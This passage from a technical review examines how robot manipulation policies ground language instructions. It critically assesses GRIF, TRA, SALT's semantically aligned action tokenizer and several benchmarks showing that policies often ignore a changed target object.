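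Earlier work had used language mainly to train a robot's vision. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained an image encoder on videos of people, aligning frames with one another over time and with descriptions of the videos. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) put text and image goals in one space by aligning each description with the last frame of its video.

### Aligning an instruction with a change

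Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, argue against aligning instructions with the last frame alone, because instructions usually describe a change. Suppose two recordings end with a pan in the middle of the table, but the pan started on the right in the one labeled "move the pan to the left" and on the left in the one labeled "move the pan to the right". If the final images are identical, an encoder given only the final image must produce the same vector for both recordings, so it can do no better than assign each instruction a probability of one half. Its contrastive loss on this pair therefore cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. An encoder that is also given the first image can bring the loss close to zero.

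Comparing the first and final images also shows which object moved. A final image alone, with a knife on the cloth and a pepper in the pan, fits both "put the knife on the cloth" and "put the pepper in the pan".

GRIF therefore has two encoders. One turns the instruction ℓ into a vector f(ℓ), and the other turns the start image s₀ and goal image g into a vector h(s₀, g). The contrastive loss has the same form as LACMA's, with cosine similarity in place of the inner product. It trains the encoders to match each instruction with the right pair of images and each pair with the right instruction. The image vector leaves out anything that happens between the two images, so it can't distinguish "pour the water slowly" from "pour the water". Myers and colleagues list this as a limitation.

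Both encoders start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP takes one image at a time, so the team duplicated the weights W of its first layer, one copy for the start image s₀ and one for the goal image g, and halved both copies. The layer then outputs ½Ws₀ + ½Wg. Swapping the two images doesn't change this sum, so before any further training the network responds identically to a move to the left and the reverse move to the right. It has to learn to distinguish the start image from the goal image from the robot data.

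As in LACMA, negatives from other scenes are often too easy to rule out because they contain different objects. GRIF therefore fills half of each 256-recording batch with recordings taken in storage order, so that many come from the same scene.

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) reports the same problem in networks that learn to solve puzzles. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze, training with a contrastive loss and negatives from other mazes produced vectors that clustered by wall layout and captured little about progress. The paper also explains why negatives from the same scene help. If the negatives share the context C of a matching pair X and X⁺, the loss gives a lower bound on the conditional information I(X; X⁺ | C), and encoding features of the context no longer reduces the loss. When C is the scene, this is the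 information about the instruction that the scene does not already supply. GRIF applies this only partly, since the other half of each batch is random.

### Learning from recordings without descriptions

GRIF's data consist of about 54,000 recordings of a WidowX 250, a small arm with a gripper, in 24 kitchen, sink and tabletop settings. Only 7,000 of the recordings have descriptions. Myers and colleagues train the encoders on those 7,000, then freeze the encoders and train the policy by imitation on all the recordings.

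The policy predicts the next action from the current camera image and a task vector. For a recording with a description, the task vector can be either f(ℓ) or h(s₀, g). For a recording without a description, it is h(s₀, g), and half the time the goal is an intermediate frame instead of the last one. Even without a description, a recording in which a spoon ends up on a towel thus teaches the policy which movements produce that change.

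At test time, the robot receives only the instruction. If the alignment worked, f("put the spoon on the towel") lies near the vectors of recordings in which a spoon moved to a towel, and the policy makes movements similar to those in the recordings.

### GRIF's results on new instructions

Myers and colleagues tested each method on 15 instructions that were absent from the training data, in three scenes. They do not describe the scenes as unseen. Each method had ten trials per instruction in the first two scenes and five in the third, for a total of 130. A trial failed if the robot grasped and moved the wrong object.

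GRIF succeeded in 103 trials, or 79%. The best baseline succeeded in 40%. It was adapted from an earlier method, BC-Z, and pulls matching instruction and image vectors together but does not push mismatched ones apart. LLfP, which trains one policy on both kinds of task without an alignment loss, succeeded in 26%. A policy that learned only from recordings with descriptions never succeeded, and neither did one that used R3M's frozen image encoder for its goals.

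The first scene is the most informative about grounding because eight different instructions applied to the same knife, pepper, towel and pot. GRIF succeeded in 59 of 80 trials there. A robot that ignored its instruction might satisfy one or two of these by luck, but not all eight. The words reach GRIF's policy only through the task vector f(ℓ), so changing the instruction intervenes on that vector. The result is therefore evidence that the policy causally uses the task vector, and LACMA's tests did not provide evidence of causal use. The result does not show what happens in the policy's later layers.

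Results from the first scene also separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of CLIP. The first row of the table is the LLfP baseline.

| CLIP encoders | Contrastive loss | Successes in 80 trials | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15 | 19 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 8 |
| Yes | No | 33 | 41 |
| Yes | Yes | 59 | 74 |

With CLIP, the contrastive loss raised success by 33 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors if the trials are independent. It helped on all eight instructions. The largest gains were on "place the knife in front of the microwave" and "move the pan in front of the cloth", which went from no successes in 20 trials to 13. This is much clearer evidence than LACMA's that an alignment loss helps. But the loss did not help without CLIP, so 7,000 descriptions were probably too few to teach the model to match instructions to goals from scratch.

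Removing the start image lowered success to 41%. This is a large drop, but the paper's per-task results contradict its claim that this version "fails almost completely".

Removing the 47,000 recordings without descriptions lowered success to 48%. A policy with CLIP and the alignment loss can therefore follow some new instructions without such recordings, although Myers and colleagues conclude from the failed baselines that any success with new instructions requires them. They attribute the drop mainly to clumsier handling of objects, not to misunderstood instructions. If they are right, the extra recordings taught the robot how to move, and the alignment loss and CLIP connected the movements to words.

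### Aligning the present with the future

"Open the drawer, and then take the mushroom out of the drawer" combines two tasks that a robot may have learned only separately. Many systems use a planner to split such instructions into steps. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, try to get the same behaviour from the representation alone. TRA has an encoder φ for the current state, ψ for future states and goals, and ξ for instructions. Its loss is the sum of three parts:

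L = L_imitation + L_contrastive(φ(sₜ), ψ(sₜ₊ₖ)) + L_contrastive(ψ(g), ξ(ℓ))

The first part trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated action, given either the instruction's vector ξ(ℓ) or a future state's vector ψ(sₜ₊ₖ). The second part, the temporal loss, matches each state with a later state from the same recording. The gap k is random and averages about 20 steps, or four seconds. The third part matches the final image with the instruction. As written, ψ takes only the goal image as input, so TRA drops the start image that mattered so much in GRIF.

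Suppose one recording goes from a closed drawer to an open one, and another goes from an open drawer to a mushroom on the table. No recording starts with the drawer closed and ends with the mushroom on the table, so the policy was never trained on that state and goal together. The temporal loss pulls the current-state vector of "drawer open" toward two goal vectors: that of "mushroom on the table", which comes later in the second recording, and that of "drawer open", because states a moment apart are nearly the same. The two goal vectors therefore end up close together. When the robot faces a closed drawer and its goal is "mushroom on the table", the policy acts much as it would for "drawer open". Once the drawer is open, the rest of the task matches the second recording.

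For this argument to work, the two goal vectors have to be similar enough that the robot opens the drawer for either goal, but different enough that it then stops or reaches inside as instructed. The loss doesn't guarantee this balance. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) raise another problem in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. States that never occur in the same recording are paired only as negatives, so the loss pushes "drawer closed" and "mushroom out" apart, although one can lead to the other. The risk that Ziarko and colleagues identified also applies, because the negatives come from other recordings.

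Myers and colleagues prove a bound on how much the policy's error grows on tasks longer than the demonstrations. For tasks up to α times as long, with α no greater than 2, the extra error is at most (α − 1)/(2α). The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, where each number in an action is between 0 and 1. The guarantee is weak because it allows 0.25 of extra error at twice the length, and a robot that always output 0.5 for every number would never have a total error above 0.25. The proof also assumes that the policy chooses its actions by way of intermediate waypoints, which is much of what needs proving.

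### TRA's results on new combinations

The experiments used the same kind of arm and more than 50,000 recordings with 72,000 descriptions, so labels were no longer scarce. All four test scenes were new. Three of the 13 tasks had one step and resembled tasks in the training data, while the other ten combined familiar steps in new ways. Each task had five to ten trials with TRA and usually five with each baseline. The table gives average success rates across tasks, in percent.

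| Tasks | TRA | TRA without temporal loss | LCBC | Octo | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, such as opening a drawer (3) | 73 | 53 | 47 | 40 | 47 |
| Repeated similar steps, such as moving several spoons (4) | 90 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Broad instructions, such as "put the food items on the plate" (3) | 83 | 0 | 33 | 7 | 43 |
| Different steps in order (3) | 60 | 0 | 13 | 33 | 7 |
| All 13 | 78 | 20 | 31 | 26 | 27 |

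LCBC imitates demonstrations, using the instruction as an extra input, without alignment. Octo is a policy pretrained on a larger collection of robot data. AWR is a reinforcement learning method that gives more weight to demonstrated actions that seem to bring the robot closer to its goal.

TRA's lead over the baselines was not statistically significant on the one-step tasks, but it was large on new combinations, as expected from the chaining argument. The paper calls the version without the temporal loss "GRIF". Comparing TRA with GRIF isolates the effect of that loss, since both versions learn from the same data and align goals with instructions.

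The temporal loss helped almost as much when the robot received a goal image instead of an instruction, so little of the gain can be credited to language. With goal images, TRA succeeded 72% of the time and the version without the temporal loss 18%. That version also did no better than LCBC when given instructions, so aligning instructions with goals brought no visible benefit by itself. One reason may be that it lacks the start image, whose removal greatly hurt the original GRIF. Because of this difference, the label "GRIF" is somewhat misleading, and the baseline's 20% is weak evidence about the 2023 method.

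TRA's tests show less clearly than GRIF's that the instructions determined the robot's behaviour. The TRA paper does not report trials with different instructions for the same arrangement of objects, so the robot may sometimes have been able to infer the task from the objects alone.

The temporal loss helped less in simulated tests without language. In some tasks of the OGBench benchmark, simulated robots learn from short stretches of a maze and must then cross longer ones. Myers and colleagues found that TRA beat plain imitation on four of the five tasks designed to test whether robots can chain short behaviors together. For a humanoid robot in a medium-sized maze, success rose from 29% with plain imitation to 46% with TRA, but in a ball-moving task it fell from 25% to 17%.

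Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on these five tasks, where TRA averaged 26% and imitation 21%. On three tasks with camera images as input, TRA averaged 28% and imitation 34%. They were promoting a rival method, but they did tune the weight of TRA's loss separately for each environment. The physical robot also works from images, so its large gain from TRA may depend on something specific to that set-up, such as the pretrained encoders or the kind of tasks.

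### Measuring alignment apart from success

GRIF also tested the encoders without the robot. It took instructions from recordings held out of training and ranked 256 pairs of start and goal images by similarity to each instruction. With 7,000 descriptions in training, the right pair was among the top five 86% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. This fell to 81% with 5,000 descriptions, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000.

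The versions without CLIP or without the start image scored below 73% on this test and completed fewer tasks, so better alignment went with better behaviour in these comparisons. Myers and colleagues do not say whether the 256 candidates came from the same scene. If they came from many scenes, an encoder could often find the right pair from the objects named in the instruction, without encoding what should happen to them.

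Success also depended on more than alignment. The encoders learn only from recordings with descriptions, so the version of GRIF trained without the 47,000 recordings that lack descriptions should have equally well-aligned vectors. But it succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 74% for the full method.

The TRA paper reports success rates but no separate measure of alignment with language. Lawson and colleagues come closer to testing TRA's mechanism. They measured how well distances between vectors matched the shortest paths through a maze, and found that methods with a better match also had higher average success. Their test measured structure over time and involved no instructions. For language, the chaining argument similarly implies that the vector for "open the drawer, and then take the mushroom out of the drawer" should lie close to the vector for an image of the open drawer. The TRA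 paper does not report this comparison, which would require only the trained encoders.

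## Robot action codes trained to preserve the meaning of verbs (SALT, 2026)

LACMA, GRIF and TRA connect language to what an agent sees or to the goal it should reach. But "turn the lever" and "push the lever" also differ in how the arm must move. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Reconstruction* that the codes many robot policies use to represent movements lose part of this difference before the policies begin to learn instructions. Their remedy, SALT (Semantically ALigned action Tokenizer), raised a small policy's success rate in simulation from 43% to 72%. However, the new codes reveal only slightly more about the verb than the old ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving meaning better.

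### How movements become tokens

A language model generates text by predicting one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A VLA can produce movements in the same way if an action tokenizer converts each stretch of movement into tokens. Some VLAs use these tokens only in training, and an action expert produces the final movement.

The simplest tokenizer, binning, divides the range of each number in an action into intervals, usually 256, and uses the interval's index as the token. With seven numbers per time step, eight steps take 56 tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found in *FAST* that binning works badly for high-frequency control, because consecutive tokens are so alike that a model can do well in training by copying the last one. Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses the movement by describing it as a sum of waves, as JPEG does for images, then rounding the coefficients and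 merging frequent combinations into single tokens. A third kind of tokenizer, the VQ-VAE, learns a codebook of vectors. An encoder turns the movement into a vector, the nearest codebook entry replaces that vector, and a decoder turns the entry back into a movement.

None of these methods takes language into account, and minimizing reproduction error can give movements described by different verbs the same code. In a made-up example, three numbers describe a movement: how far the hand travels, how much it rotates around a vertical axis and how much it rotates around a horizontal one. One "turn" is (0.8, 0.1, 0), another "turn" is (0.2, 0.1, 0), and a "flip" is (0.8, 0, 0.1). A codebook with only two entries has to merge two of these movements and reproduce both as their average. Merging the two turns gives a total squared error of 0.18, while merging the first turn with the flip gives only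 0.01, so a tokenizer that minimizes this error will use the same code for the first turn and the flip.

### Estimating verb information in bits

To find out how much a movement reveals about the verb, Li and colleagues used the dataset from *BridgeData V2* (2023), in which people remotely operate a WidowX arm, the same kind that GRIF and TRA used. They extracted the main verb from each instruction and kept verbs with at least 30 training examples, which left 27,271 episodes and 17 verbs. "Move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes. The estimate uses the formula:

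I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the verb, and X is the movement, the first and last camera images, or both. H(Y), calculated from the verbs' frequencies, is 2.717 bits. To estimate H(Y | X), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the verb from X, then averaged −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct verb on held-out episodes. A classifier that always gave the correct verb a probability of one half would score 1 bit. The last column of the table converts each average back into a probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct verbs.

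| Input to the classifier | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Information about the verb (bits) | Typical probability of the correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only verb frequencies | 2.717 | 0 | 15% |
| Movement | 1.457 | 1.260 | 36% |
| First and last images | 1.234 | 1.483 | 43% |
| Both | 1.175 | 1.542 | 44% |

Adding the movement to the images provides 0.059 more bits of information, and adding the images to the movement provides 0.282 more. The other 1.201 bits are available from either source alone.

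Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) recommend this kind of subtraction in *Conditional probing* for finding out what one source adds to another. They stress that the result measures the information a particular kind of classifier can use, which may differ from the true mutual information. A better image model might find some of the 0.059 bits in the two images, and a video of the whole episode would show much of the movement.

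About two thirds of the 0.059 bits come from "move" and "put", which people often use interchangeably. The operators wrote the instructions themselves, so part of this signal could reflect personal habit if those who prefer "put" also steer the arm differently. For "turn", the movement adds only 0.001 bits. The verb appears in only 192 episodes, and the two images already provide 0.045 of the 0.050 bits it contributes to the total entropy. There is therefore some evidence that movements carry verb information that the images don't, but it is weak.

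### Verb information after compression

Li and colleagues then trained the same classifier on tokens instead of continuous movements. It recovered less than the original 1.26 bits with all three kinds of tokenizer, and stronger compression generally reduced the amount further. Macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts each verb equally, however rare, was 53.0 for continuous movements, 43.1 for binning with 256 intervals, and 34.8 for both a FAST tokenizer and a VQ-VAE.

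The ten-point drop for binning is surprising, because 256 intervals preserve the movement almost exactly and so can lose little information about the verb. The drop probably occurs because the classifier receives the tokens as arbitrary symbols and has to learn from examples that interval 130 is next to interval 131. In Hewitt and colleagues' terms, the information is still there but is harder to use. A VLA has the same problem, because it also has to learn what each action token means.

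### Training the codes to produce the instruction

SALT starts from a VQ-VAE with seven codebooks of 256 entries each. The first codebook supplies the entry closest to the encoder's vector, the second supplies the entry closest to what is left over, and so on. Eight time steps thus become seven tokens, and the sum of the seven entries is a vector q from which the decoder reproduces the movement. SALT adds a third term to the usual loss:

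L = L_reconstruction + L_codebook + λ · L_language

The codebook term keeps the encoder's vectors close to the entries that replace them. For the language term, the vectors q₁ to q_M of a whole episode enter a frozen, pretrained vision-language model as if they were words, along with a short prompt. The model has to generate the episode's instruction, w₁ to w_T:

L_language = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, q₁ … q_M)

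Because the model is frozen, training can reduce this loss only by changing the tokenizer. If turns and flips had identical codes, the model could not determine which verb to generate, so training favors different codes for the two movements. After this stage, Li and colleagues discard the language model, freeze the tokenizer and train the robot policy as usual.

The tokenizer receives no camera images, so its codes cannot match the instruction by recording the scene, as LACMA's states could. But the model has to predict "spoon" as well as "turn", so the codes may also encode links between movements and objects.

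### Generative and contrastive losses

SALT's generative loss requires the codes to predict the words of their instruction, whereas a contrastive loss would only require them to match that instruction better than they match other instructions, called negatives. Both losses give a lower bound on the information that the codes carry about the instruction. The generative bound is the entropy of the instructions minus the average loss per instruction, and unlike the contrastive bound, it is not limited by the number of candidates. The generative loss also avoids a problem with negatives, which is that a contrastive loss may push apart two identical movements because one person wrote "put the corn in the pot" and another wrote "place the corn in the pot".

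LaDA, which Weng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Language-Grounded Decoupled Action Representation for Robotic Manipulation*, keeps the contrastive loss but allows partial matches. It describes each action with three phrases, which give the distance and direction of the shift, the angle and axis of the rotation, and whether the gripper opens or closes. The similarity of actions i and j is the weighted share of phrases that match:

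S_ij = α · M_translation + β · M_rotation + γ · M_gripper

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Each M is 1 if the two actions match in that respect, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, two actions that differ only in rotation have a similarity S_ij of 2/3. The loss multiplies each pair's usual contrastive term by S_ij, so it pulls these two actions together less strongly than it would if they matched perfectly.

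LaDA also differs from SALT in what it aligns. It computes its vectors from the camera image and the instruction, so the loss trains the policy's internal state to indicate what kind of movement should come next. LaDA uses a formula to derive its phrases from the motor commands, whereas SALT learns from sentences that people wrote. LaDA has no separate phrase for "sweep", which describes a pattern over many time steps.

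On LIBERO, LaDA succeeded in 93.6% of trials. When Weng and colleagues replaced the graded similarities with all-or-nothing ones, success fell to 75.5%. The drop was almost as large on the Object suite (from 99.2% to 82.8%), which a policy can solve without reading the instruction, as on the Goal suite (from 93.6% to 76.6%). The graded loss therefore seems to have improved the robot's movements in general more than its use of language. There is some evidence that LaDA transfers to new instructions, since it succeeded 12.3% of the time on a "push" task that was absent from training, while a comparison policy never did.

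*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to SALT because it applies a contrastive loss to an action tokenizer. The loss matches the encoder's vectors with features that a frozen vision-language model computes from the images and the instruction together, so the scene can help with the match, which SALT rules out. X-Tokenizer scored 69.25 on long tasks, compared with 61.0 for FAST, but it combines the contrastive loss with two other new training signals.

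### SALT's results in SimplerEnv

SimplerEnv, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), tests policies in simulation after they have learned from real robots. Li and colleagues trained three versions of miniVLA, a policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, that differed only in their tokenizer. Each version attempted each of four tasks 24 times, or 96 rollouts per version.

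| | FAST | VQ-VAE | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel (% success) | 54.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Carrot on plate (% success) | 29.2 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| Green block on yellow block (% success) | 20.8 | 33.3 | 70.8 |
| Eggplant in basket (% success) | 20.8 | 33.3 | 79.2 |
| All tasks (% success) | 31.2 | 42.7 | 71.9 |
| Verb decodability of the tokens (macro-F1) | 30.3 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.088 |

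The VQ-VAE is the same tokenizer as SALT without the language loss. SALT leads it by 29.2 points, which is more than four standard errors, so chance variation in the rollouts is unlikely to explain the gap. The standard error does not account for differences between training runs, since Li and colleagues report one policy per tokenizer.

The results for single tasks are less reliable. In *ActionCodec*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 120 trials per task instead of 24 because scores on this benchmark vary widely, and Lian and colleagues ran 480 trials. Dong and colleagues list a score of 49.0% for miniVLA with its original tokenizer, which is also a VQ-VAE. That is close to the 42.7% here, but the original version stacked the blocks 70% of the time and moved the eggplant only 14% of the time. SALT's large gain in stacking may therefore be partly due to an unusually weak baseline.

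Some of SALT's codes specialize in verbs. In one code, 98% of the movements come from "flip" episodes, and in another, 74% come from "turn" episodes. The VQ-VAE puts nearly all of the same movements into codes that mix many verbs. SALT's "turn" code also covers episodes with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes turning a lever without using the word. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the code tracks meaning instead of wording. The 98% figure for "flip" may come from very few episodes, because "flip" is not among the 17 verbs and so probably had fewer than 30 training examples.

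Across the whole vocabulary, the specialization is modest. Li and colleagues guessed each episode's verb by majority vote from the first two of the seven tokens. They were right 46.3% of the time with SALT, 43.6% with the VQ-VAE and 35.0% with FAST. Always guessing "move" would be right about 33% of the time.

### Why success rose more than decodability

The 1.8-point gain in macro-F1 somewhat understates the change. Plain accuracy rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, slightly above the 58.0% for continuous movements. Macro-F1 rose from 38.3 to 43.7 in the trained policy's vectors for its action tokens. Small improvements also accumulate over a task. A demonstration lasts about 37 time steps, or roughly five chunks. If all five chunks had to succeed, and each succeeded independently, a rise in success per chunk from 84% to 94% would be enough to produce SALT's gain. That would still cut failures per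 chunk by more than half, which is a large effect to attribute to a slight improvement in how well the codes preserve verbs.

Comparing all three tokenizers makes verbs an even less likely explanation. Switching from FAST to the VQ-VAE raised decodability by 7.0 points and success by 11.5, while switching from the VQ-VAE to SALT raised decodability by only 1.8 points but success by 29.2. The four test tasks also require little distinction between verbs. Three of the instructions use "put", and the fourth uses "stack", which is not one of the 17 verbs.

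The language loss may instead have made the codes easier to predict. Dong and colleagues measured how many tokens stay the same from one chunk of movement to the next, and raised this overlap to 70% with a contrastive loss. After 500 training steps, their policy succeeded in 33.4% of LIBERO Goal trials, compared with 8.2% for an ordinary VQ-VAE. Matching codes to instructions increased the overlap, but so did a loss that used no language and only pulled neighbouring chunks together. SALT's language loss may have made its codes more stable in the same way, but Li and colleagues do not report the overlap between chunks.

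Other work also suggests that reconstruction accuracy is not the most important property of action codes. Across 55 evaluations in *ActionPiece* (2026), success correlated more strongly with how well the codes preserved which movements are close to each other (rank correlation 0.68) than with reconstruction accuracy (0.54). In *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026), the tokenizer with the larger reconstruction error produced tokens that were easier to predict, with 0.75 bits less entropy per position. SALT fits this pattern, since its reconstruction error is 10% higher than the VQ-VAE's.

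SimplerEnv is also a limited test of whether a policy follows language, mainly because each of its four scenes comes with only one instruction. The test therefore cannot show whether a different instruction would change what the robot does. The instruction does seem necessary, because Lian and colleagues found that a policy trained without it succeeded almost 0% of the time. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 VLAs by how well the similarities between their features matched the similarities between robot movements. Success in SimplerEnv correlated with this match for image features (r = 0.69) but not clearly for text features (r = 0.24), although with only 12 models, the difference between the two correlations could be chance.

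Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the better-organized codes cause the higher success rate, and that they tested only one small model, trained on one dataset, in simulation. Comparison with a tokenizer that has equally stable codes but no language loss would show whether meaning matters. The policy also needs a test in which only the verb changes, such as "turn the lever" and "push the lever" in the same scene, because a separate code for turning is useful only if the policy selects it when told to turn. Verb decodability does not measure this, since the classifier reads the codes of movements that a person demonstrated.

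## Robots that encode a new target but reach for the old one

Researchers can tell whether a policy follows instructions only if they give it more than one in the same scene. The SimplerEnv tests of SALT did not do this. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. All four policies reached for the old object in more than 86% of simulated trials. Yet probes recovered the new object's identity almost perfectly from the internal states of the two policies that were probed. The behavioural result is solid, and several other groups have found much the same. The probe result is weaker than it seems, because the probes read the same tokens that carried the object's name into the network.

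### The same table with a new target

The simulated tests used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite. Each scene has a basket and six objects, and the robot learned to put only one of those objects in the basket in that scene. Jiang and colleagues kept the layout and the robot's starting position but asked for each of the other five objects. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Every object is the training target in another of the ten scenes, so the policy was trained on the same objects and commands, but not on this combination of command and scene.

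The team also ran the test on real robots, in six scenes with the same six objects. A robot "goes for" an object if it makes a committed approach or tries to handle it. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Setting | Policy | Goes for new target | Completes new task | Goes for old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
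| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Every policy went for the new target less often than a robot picking one of the six objects at random, which would do so in 17% of trials. In simulation, π0.5 completed the task in 88% of the trials in which it went for the new target, so clumsiness is not its main problem there.

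FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change, but this did not help them here. If each scene comes with one task in training, the network can predict both the future video and the action from the scene alone, so learning to predict video doesn't make it any more likely to use the instruction.

These trials can't show whether the robot returns to the old object or to its usual location. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two using a policy trained to put a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named another fruit in the scene, the policy still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. When the instruction stayed the same but the fruit swapped places with another object, the policy grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and reached for its old location in the rest, so it had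 apparently memorized the location more than the fruit.

### LIBERO-CF and LangGap

Two earlier benchmarks also give new instructions in LIBERO's existing scenes. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks and scores each trial on both the new task and the old one. Its "grounding rate" is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object in question, so it measures behaviour, not internal states. π0.5 touched the new target in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. It touched the old target in 65.6% and completed the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA policy, completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%.

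*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) introduced 59 new tasks and ran each 20 times. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. LangGap scores only whether the robot completes the new task, so the results do not show where the robot went when it failed. The table breaks down π0.5's success on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What is new in the instruction | Tasks | Success on new task (%) |
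|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | A former background object as target | 15 | 24.4 |
| LIBERO-CF | Another object as target | 10 | 5.8 |
| LIBERO-CF | New targets in long tasks | 10 | 15.8 |
| LIBERO-CF | Objects absent from fine-tuning | 15 | 6.9 |
| LangGap | Object, in Object scenes | 22 | 37.7 |
| LangGap | Object, in Goal scenes | 8 | 33.8 |
| LangGap | Object, in Spatial scenes | 8 | 1.9 |
| LangGap | Which of two bowls, in Spatial scenes | 5 | 11.0 |
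| LangGap | Opening a drawer, in Spatial scenes | 3 | 31.7 |
| LangGap | Destination, in Spatial scenes | 12 | 0.0 |
| LangGap | Destination, in the Goal scene | 1 | 0.0 |

Hou and Zhao emphasize that the policy had a 29.3% success rate overall with new objects but never succeeded in 260 trials with new destinations. They conclude that it ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction. But 12 of the 13 destination tasks are in Spatial scenes, where the policy also almost always failed with new objects. Outside those scenes, the only evidence for this conclusion is one task with 20 trials.

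π0.5's success rate with a new object in an Object scene was 5.8% on LIBERO-CF, 11.5% in Jiang and colleagues' test and 37.7% on LangGap. Xu and colleagues' similar test gave 1%. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this variation, since success on LangGap's new-object tasks ranged from 0% to 80%. Hou and Zhao suspect that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction resembles a pattern from training. Success fell sharply in every test when the target changed, but none of the percentages is a stable measure of how well π0.5 follows instructions.

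*When Vision Overrides Language* also removed the old target from the 15 scenes with background objects while keeping the new instructions the same, which raised π0.5's success from 24.4% to 54.4%. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%. Even a policy that ignores language would probably improve somewhat, because it has one fewer wrong object to choose. But a rise of 30 points suggests that π0.5 could often have carried out the instruction and that seeing the old target stopped it from doing so. The paper's remedy, which exaggerates the difference between the actions a policy produces with and without the instruction, raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO-CF to 21.7%.

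### Sensitivity without obedience

The tests with corrupted text showed that the policies do respond to language. An unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success to 11.7% on the Goal suite, but only to 64.9% on the Object suite. Among the world action models, FastWAM fell to 4.8% on Goal and 87.0% on Object, and LingBot-VA fell to 12.0% and 49.2%. Jiang and colleagues also tested the policies on the 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. Unrelated sentences lowered every policy's success by 30% to 58% of its original value.

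These scores count success on the original task, and an unrelated sentence gives the robot no instruction to follow. Replacing the target gives it a new instruction, so this test can show whether the robot does what the text says or only reacts to a change in it. The results for π0.5 on the Object suite, including a no-text test from *When Vision Overrides Language*, are as follows.

| Instruction | Completes the old task (%) |
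|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 |
| Names another object in the scene | 69.5 |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.9 |
| None | 56.6 |

Asking for the milk disrupted the ketchup task almost as much as an unrelated sentence did. Success on the old task fell by about 29 percentage points, while the robot completed the new task in 11.5% of trials. The new word therefore mostly made the robot worse at the old task.

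π0.5 still completed 96.6% of Object tasks in the random-noun test, which seems to contradict this but is only weak evidence that the target's name doesn't matter. For LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues replaced only words on a list of 45 nouns, which includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "ketchup", "milk", "juice", "soup" or "dressing". If they applied the list as described, five of the ten Object instructions kept the full name of the target and lost only the word "basket". Target replacement is therefore a better test of whether the name matters.

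### Reading actions from intermediate layers

Jiang and colleagues used a method they call an action lens to test whether a new instruction affects the computation before the arm moves. In flow matching, the output layer that predicts a direction normally receives only the state of the action network's last layer. The action lens also puts each earlier layer's state through this output layer, which gives a rough estimate of the action at that point. π0.5 has 18 layers and uses ten flow-matching steps, so the method produces 180 estimates for each block of actions.

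The researchers then compare the estimate â_q under a changed instruction q with the estimate under the original instruction, at the same layer and step:

D_q = (1/d) ‖â_q − â_original‖²

Here d is the number of values in the estimate, so D_q is the mean squared difference. Both runs use the same camera images, robot position and starting noise. In all four models, a noun for something outside the scene generally changed the estimates least, the name of another visible object changed them more, and an unrelated sentence changed them most.

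The new instruction therefore reaches the part of the network that produces movement, but D_q measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Suppose the original estimate for sideways movement is −0.4, toward the ketchup on the left, and the milk is on the right. Under the milk instruction, an estimate of −0.3 would shift the movement slightly toward the milk and −0.5 would shift it away, but both give a squared difference of 0.01. Unrelated sentences produce the largest differences, which also shows that D_q does not measure obedience. Projecting the change onto the direction from the old target to the new one would be more informative.

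The differences generally grew in later steps, partly because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can accumulate. The evidence is also limited, since the analysis uses one successful run per model.

### What the linear probes recover

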